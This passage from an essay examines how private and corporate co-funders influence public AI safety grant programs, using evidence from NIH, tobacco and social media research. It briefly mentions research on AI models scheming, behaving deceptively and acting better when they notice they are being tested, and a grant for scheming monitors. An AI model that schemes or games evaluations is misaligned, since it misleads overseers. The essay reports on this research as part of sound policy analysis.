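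At least four of the 11 grants went to people or organizations that already had money from one of the project's backers. Schmidt Sciences had donated to LawZero, and three of the grantees CIFAR supports already held CIFAR chairs. The field is so small that an unbiased panel could have produced a similar figure. The only good way to check for bias would be to compare the winners with the 41 shortlisted teams that missed out.

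#### Research that companies might not like

The Alignment Project funded work that could be uncomfortable for its corporate backers. If the ELLIS team shows that models behave better when they notice a test, that finding will weaken the safety results that AI companies publish about their own systems. Better estimates of rare failures would let outsiders compare one company's models with another's. Both projects could produce embarrassing results without a company's permission, though good access to its models would help.

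Even a fund set up by AI companies has paid for some research of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes 11 grants totaling more than $5 million. One went to Apollo Research for monitors that detect scheming without looking inside the model. Scheming is when an AI agent secretly works toward its own goals. Another grant went to the California Institute of Technology for detecting biological threats.

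Companies have practical reasons to want such tools, because an agent that schemes against its user is a bad product. They may be less keen to support research on whether they should release a model, or on how much market power they have. None of the grants described here covers either subject, but neither fits easily into the calls. A company that wanted to avoid a question would do so more reliably by narrowing the scope of a call than by choosing sympathetic reviewers.

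### Why the counts can mislead

The list of funded projects doesn't show whether reviewers preferred some subjects, because it leaves out the rejected proposals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NSF received 50 proposals on physical systems and 20 on generative AI, and funded one in ten of each. It would fund five projects on physical systems and two on generative AI, as it did in the first round, without preferring either subject. If it had received only four proposals on generative AI, the same two awards would mean that half of them succeeded, which would suggest that reviewers strongly favored the subject. NSF has the proposal counts needed to settle this and could publish them by topic without identifying any applicant.

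Researchers also choose where to apply. Someone who distrusts Amazon might never have applied to the fairness program it co-funded, and a specialist in robot safety would have found little in the Alignment Project that fit their work. So their absence from the list of grantees is not evidence of how the panels judged proposals.

The programs' dates also matter to the comparison. The first proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems were due in May 2023, when many researchers had only recently begun to work with large language models. By the Alignment Project's deadline in September 2025, those models were far more capable and there was much more evidence that they could behave deceptively. Some of NSF's grantees would probably have proposed different projects two years later. NSF's own language changed in less than two years. The synopsis of the call doesn't mention generative AI, but the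 announcement of the winners does, although only two of the projects are about it.

Finally, applicants write abstracts to win grants. According to its summary, the project at UCLA and Illinois will reduce unexpected failures, prevent discrimination, align AI with human values and build public trust. The ELLIS announcement connects one study of test awareness to six of the Alignment Project's research areas. Both projects may do all of this, but a coder who counted every subject an abstract mentions would mostly measure how closely applicants had followed the call. Counting only the main subject reduces this problem but requires more judgment about which subject is the main one.

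### After the joint money ended

The fairness program ended on schedule after its third call. Todd Leen, one of its directors, told Brookings that NSF was "not walking away from these important research issues" and would absorb the work into its computer science directorate. Brookings warned that fairness research could then have no budget line of its own and no single report on what NSF had funded.

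That makes it hard to apply the test of what happens when a partner leaves. NSF may have kept funding just as much fairness research under other names, or much less. After 2025, the federal government's hostility to research connected with diversity would obscure any effect of Amazon's departure. The best period to examine is therefore between the last joint awards in 2022 and the end of 2024. A search of NSF abstracts could compare that period with the years before and during the partnership.

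NSF has archived Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, but it still funds safety research through AI Forge, without money from Open Philanthropy. AI Forge includes interpretability, which was rare among the earlier program's first grants, and defense against attacks, which the earlier call for proposals excluded. It is unclear whether Open Philanthropy caused NSF's continued interest in AI safety, since AI Forge's topics came from the White House.

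The Alignment Project is too recent for this test. The two-year project at ELLIS, for example, should run until about early 2028.

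## Measured effects of funders on what researchers study

A list of grants can't show what the winners would have studied without the money. Suppose papers on deception in language models become more common after a funder announces a call for proposals on the subject. Some of their authors may have switched from other topics. Others may have entered research recently and picked the subject because there was money for it. The rest may have used the call's wording to describe work they were already doing.

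Suppose, with invented numbers, that the field goes from 100 papers a year to 160, and that 20 of the extra papers come from switching, 10 from entry and 30 from relabeling. Research on the subject has grown by only 30 papers, and other fields have lost 20. A co-funder that looked only at the total would think its money had produced twice as much new research on the subject as it had.

### The price of a new topic

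The most careful measurement of researchers switching topics comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines two ways of applying for funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Scientists may propose almost any health research in NIH's open competitions, while its targeted calls reserve money for particular subjects, much as an earmarked track does.

Myers paired each scientist who might have applied with each targeted call, for a total of about 20.2 million pairs. Roughly one pair in 1,800 led to an application. Myers estimated how much the chance of an application rose when a call offered more money or was closer to the scientist's earlier papers. A bigger budget also attracts more rivals, which deters some applicants, so the model holds the expected number of rivals constant. In one version of the model, this adjustment raised the estimated effect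 of money by about 70 percent.

To measure closeness, Myers used an algorithm developed to find related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The similarity of documents *a* and *b* is a sum over all topics *j*:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = Σ *w*(*j*, *a*) × *w*(*j*, *b*), where *w*(*j*, *x*) = λ(*j*, *x*) × √(1/*f*(*j*))

Here *f* is how common a topic is across all documents, and λ depends on how often the topic occurs in document *x*. Each weight contains 1/√*f*, so multiplying the two gives a factor of 1/*f*. Other things equal, sharing a topic that is 100 times rarer therefore adds 100 times as much to the score. This is useful because two papers on the same obscure virus probably have more in common than two papers that both mention cancer.

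Myers found that getting a scientist to work one standard deviation further from their past research took about four times as much expected funding. The abstract of an earlier draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year.

A one-standard-deviation change in research topic is small enough that an outsider might not notice it. Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a close next project, and a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away.

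Scientists' decisions to apply depended far more on how similar their work was to the call than on the money offered. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers suggests this is because a single piece of laboratory equipment can cost over $100,000, specialized knowledge takes years to acquire, and scientists have preferences about what they work on.

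The study's great advantage is that it includes unsuccessful applicants, whereas most studies of research topics include only published papers. But NIH didn't choose the subjects of its calls at random, since staff told Myers that they used targeted calls to fill "portfolio gaps", subjects on which NIH had no active grants. If scientists avoided those subjects for other reasons, such as poor prospects of success, the estimate exaggerates the cost of switching. Relabeling would have the opposite effect, because applicants who borrowed the call's vocabulary would seem more willing to switch than they were.

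In Myers's comparison of NIH grant applications, researchers who hadn't yet won a major NIH grant submitted 19.5 percent of the applications to targeted calls and 25.9 percent of those to open competitions. So targeted calls didn't especially attract newcomers to NIH. This is weak evidence about whether they drew researchers into new subjects, because someone new to NIH may have studied the same subject for years and an experienced grantee may be new to it.

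If anything like this price applies to AI safety, a joint program can't pay many researchers to move far from their current work. The largest Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants were only about $375,000 a year if spread over four years. Five of the 11 first-round projects were about physical or autonomous systems, as one would expect if researchers mostly proposed work close to what they already did.

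Getting researchers to change subjects probably costs less in AI, where they can often start on a new one with rented computing and a public model. Researchers also had strong reasons besides grants to start studying language models after 2022. No comparable estimate for AI safety appears to exist.

### Changing the words and keeping the topic

The best recent evidence of relabeling concerns words that researchers wanted to avoid. *Science under Threat* (2026) examines what economists wrote after the US government restricted certain terms in federal grant documents and agency communications. It compares economists at universities that depend heavily on federal money with those at universities that depend on it less, and uses British universities as a further check.

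Economists at the more dependent universities used the flagged environmental words less often, but they don't seem to have written less about the environment. The estimates are imprecise, so they may have written somewhat less about it.

The restrictions didn't apply to economists' working papers, and few economists have federal grants, so *Science under Threat* attributes the change to self-censorship. A funder's preferences can apparently affect people who have never taken its money, if their university depends on that money. A foundation that contributes $5 million to one program has far less power over a university than the federal government does, so its indirect effect should be much smaller.

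The same thing could happen in reverse when a call rewards certain words. Counting how often computer scientists wrote "safety" or "alignment" before and after a joint call would probably overestimate the call's effect on their research.

### Sponsors and agendas in health research

Researchers have studied company sponsorship far more than joint public programs. Lisa Bero, Alice Fabbri and colleagues searched for every study, in any field, of how industry sponsorship affects research agendas, and found 36. Bero described their review at a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

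Nineteen of these studies compared research topics across sponsors and found that companies tend to favor subjects that lead to something they can sell. Seven analyzed companies' internal documents. Ten used surveys or interviews and found that researchers were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that Fabbri and colleagues found that 40 percent of the projects food companies sponsored looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of poor health, while 10 percent looked at highly processed food. Food companies would clearly prefer people to blame inactivity. But these percentages cover only sponsored projects, so they don't show how far the companies' choices differed from those of other nutrition researchers. The companies may also have sponsored people who already studied exercise.

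Internal documents are better evidence of funders' intent. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) describes how tobacco companies paid for research that blamed other causes for the harm from smoking. When they couldn't do that, they steered money toward the basic science of cancer. This is an extreme case, and no such documents have come out of the joint AI safety programs.

In *Why researchers change direction*, Coburn used interviews with 21 biomedical scientists to study why researchers switch topics, which a list of papers can't reveal. But *Whose shoulders is health research standing on* points out that researchers may not notice outside influences on their own agendas, and that earlier studies disagree about whether industry ties have skewed university research at all.

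Foundations have received less attention. *Funding CRISPR* (2020) used the acknowledgments in papers on CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, to compare funders at the University of California and at a group of Boston-area institutions. Government agencies spread their money widely, while philanthropies concentrated on specific developments of the technology. Many projects had several funders, and acknowledgments don't show what each one's money changed. The philanthropies could have steered the research or backed promising work already under way.

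### Company money and AI research

Critics argue that large technology companies already set the agenda for AI research. Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025), in *Irresponsible AI*, blame these companies for the field's focus on ever-larger, general-purpose systems. They cite an earlier finding that the share of papers at two leading conferences with an author from a large technology company rose from 13 percent in 2008–09 to 47 percent in 2018–19. This finding documents the companies' presence, but the review contains no new measurement of what university researchers would have studied otherwise.

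Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, come closer to measuring the effect of grants, because they sorted 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences by the funders that authors acknowledged. From 2018 to 2022, companies funded about 10 percent of the papers, and public or nonprofit bodies about 51 percent. To see how narrow each group was, they calculated the share of its citations that went to ten heavily cited fields:

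| Funding | Citations going to the ten fields |
|---|---|
| Company | 77% |
| Public or nonprofit | 75% |
| None acknowledged | 72% |

The gap between papers with company money and those with public money is only two percentage points. Papers with public or nonprofit money also leaned more toward theory. These differences are too small to support the idea that company grants transform what people study, but the measure is crude, because a paper on making a chatbot refuse dangerous requests could cite the same fields as one on making it sell more products. The data also end in 2022, and Gnewuch and Ruas had no separate category for papers with both company and public money, the closest match to a joint program.

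Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used a language model to pick out 1,178 on safety and reliability. Company researchers concentrated on alignment and on testing models, while most of the influential work on ethics and bias came from universities. With shared papers counted in proportion to their authors, universities published 53 papers on misinformation and similar abuses and the companies published eight, although universities had only a little over twice as many generative AI papers overall.

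Safety and reliability as a whole made up about 16 percent of the companies' papers, compared with 12 percent of the universities'. Strauss and colleagues attribute the choice of subjects partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy that emphasizes unlikely but catastrophic risks, which they think spread to universities through centers such as CHAI at Berkeley. If they are right about the philosophy, a foundation that shares it could push research in the same direction as a company, even if it has nothing to sell. But they didn't test either explanation. They also compared employers, not grants, and a company can assign topics to its own staff.

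The most detailed recent study, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026), checked 295 papers in leading journals for recent ties between their authors and Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. It counted funding, employment and joint research as ties, and found them for 49 percent of the papers. Ties were especially common in research on how people share misinformation and rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, as one would expect if companies preferred research that blames users.

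Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the companies changed researchers' priorities or supported people whose priorities were already convenient. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79 percent of the support, measured in years of funding or collaboration. This concentration fits the second explanation slightly better, because a company trying to change a whole field would presumably spread its money more widely.

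Hidden company funding is another problem. The researchers checked journal editors' résumés and found that public records showed only 14 percent of the years in which a company had funded the editors. Many authors who appear independent may therefore have had company funding too, which would usually make the two groups look more alike than they are.

Most of these studies can't separate switching, entry and relabeling:

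| Study | Switching | Entry | Relabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myers | Yes, including unsuccessful attempts | Partly, through new investigators | No |
| *Science under Threat* | Only as a change in the topics of whole groups | No | Yes |
| Interviews, such as those by Coburn | Yes, if people notice the influence and admit it | Only if they include newcomers | Possibly, if people admit it |
| *Funding CRISPR* | No | No | No |
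| Bak-Coleman and colleagues | Not separately from selection | No | No |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Not separately from selection | No | No |
| Strauss and colleagues | No, since they compare employers | No | No |

### Applying the results to a joint AI safety call

Myers's result probably applies best to jointly funded programs. Scientists weigh how much a call offers and how far it is from their work, and who supplied each dollar shouldn't matter much to them. Even a scope clause that applies to a program's whole budget can't draw scientists far from their current work. It can mainly influence which of the people already working near the subject get funded.

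Studies of private sponsorship apply less well to the two NSF programs, because private sponsors usually pick the researchers themselves, while NSF picked them in both programs. The studies apply better to the Alignment Project, where funders could score applications, and to Amazon's separate agreements with its grantees. Social media researchers, like AI safety researchers, often depend on companies for access to what they study. If companies supply the models for AI Forge projects, the findings on social media research may be a better guide to that program than studies of cash grants.

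*Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* argues that the evidence of bias is strongest for commercial sponsorship and researchers' financial interests. That evidence mostly concerns results that favor a sponsor's product. Open Philanthropy had no product to sell, so the drug and tobacco studies are a poor guide to its effect on NSF. They are more relevant to Amazon, which sold some of the kinds of systems that fairness researchers might test.

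AISI could test the effect of the Alignment Project's grants directly by comparing the later papers of the 60 winning teams with those of the 41 shortlisted teams that got nothing, after accounting for what each had published before. If the unfunded teams went on to do the same research with other money, the grants changed little. With 101 teams, the test could detect only large differences. It would also miss any effect of the call for proposals itself, because both groups had already written proposals to fit it.

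### Is outside steering a bad thing?

Some people would welcome a co-funder steering a public program, since agencies overlook some areas of research and their reviewers tend to prefer familiar ideas. In a remark that Myers quotes, Thomas Insel, who directed the National Institute of Mental Health, said NIH's own targeted calls could "open up fields that have been relatively neglected" and support risky work that might suffer in ordinary review. A foundation whose staff have followed AI safety for years may spot a neglected area before a government agency does.

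There is some evidence that directed money can be well spent. Myers found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants were more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research. *Toward a more scientific science* (2018) reports that after a star scientist dies, outsiders move into the star's field, and their papers are disproportionately likely to be highly cited. Established researchers had apparently been keeping useful newcomers out. A new funder could lower such barriers. In AI safety, however, Open Philanthropy was part of the establishment, so its influence on NSF could also have raised them for people with different ideas.

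Private groups already influence public calls for research proposals in medicine. Myers cites Hegde and Sampat, who found that lobbying by disease advocates helps determine which diseases Congress mentions to NIH, and that those diseases often become the subject of targeted calls. The lobbying tended to favor diseases that cause more suffering and offer better scientific opportunities, so the advocates gave Congress useful information as well as pressuring it. NIH staff also diluted Congress's requests. When Congress asked for research on Zika, for example, NIH included a Zika vaccine in a broader call on dangerous pathogens.

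The main objection is that public priorities need public accountability. Voters can't remove a foundation's program staff for neglecting a problem, as they can a government. Influence also depends on having something to offer, and people rejected by a biased hiring model are unlikely to have $5 million to offer NSF, however good their case for more research on hiring. The gap that one funder sees may also not be the most important one. Coburn notes that the shift toward research on particular diseases has left some diseases with much more money than others, relative to the harm they cause.

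Defenders of outside funders can reply that governments also distort research. ESWI's *How governments influence public health research* describes a review motivated by the concern that government involvement can jeopardize research integrity. The economists who dropped flagged words were responding to an accountable government rather than a private donor. Having several independent funders makes a researcher safer from pressure by any of them.

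That is a good argument for having foundations and companies fund research, but a weaker one for letting them help set the terms of a public call. Coefficient Giving has enough money to fund neglected subjects itself. A joint program gives it access to public money, NSF's reviewers and NSF's reach among university researchers. Because these belong to the public, the case for sharing control over them depends on whether the agency was persuaded or merely needed the money. If officials were persuaded, they can publish the co-funder's suggestion and their reasons for accepting it, and let other people argue for different priorities. Other people don't get that chance when the co-funder sets a condition in private, even if the topic is excellent.
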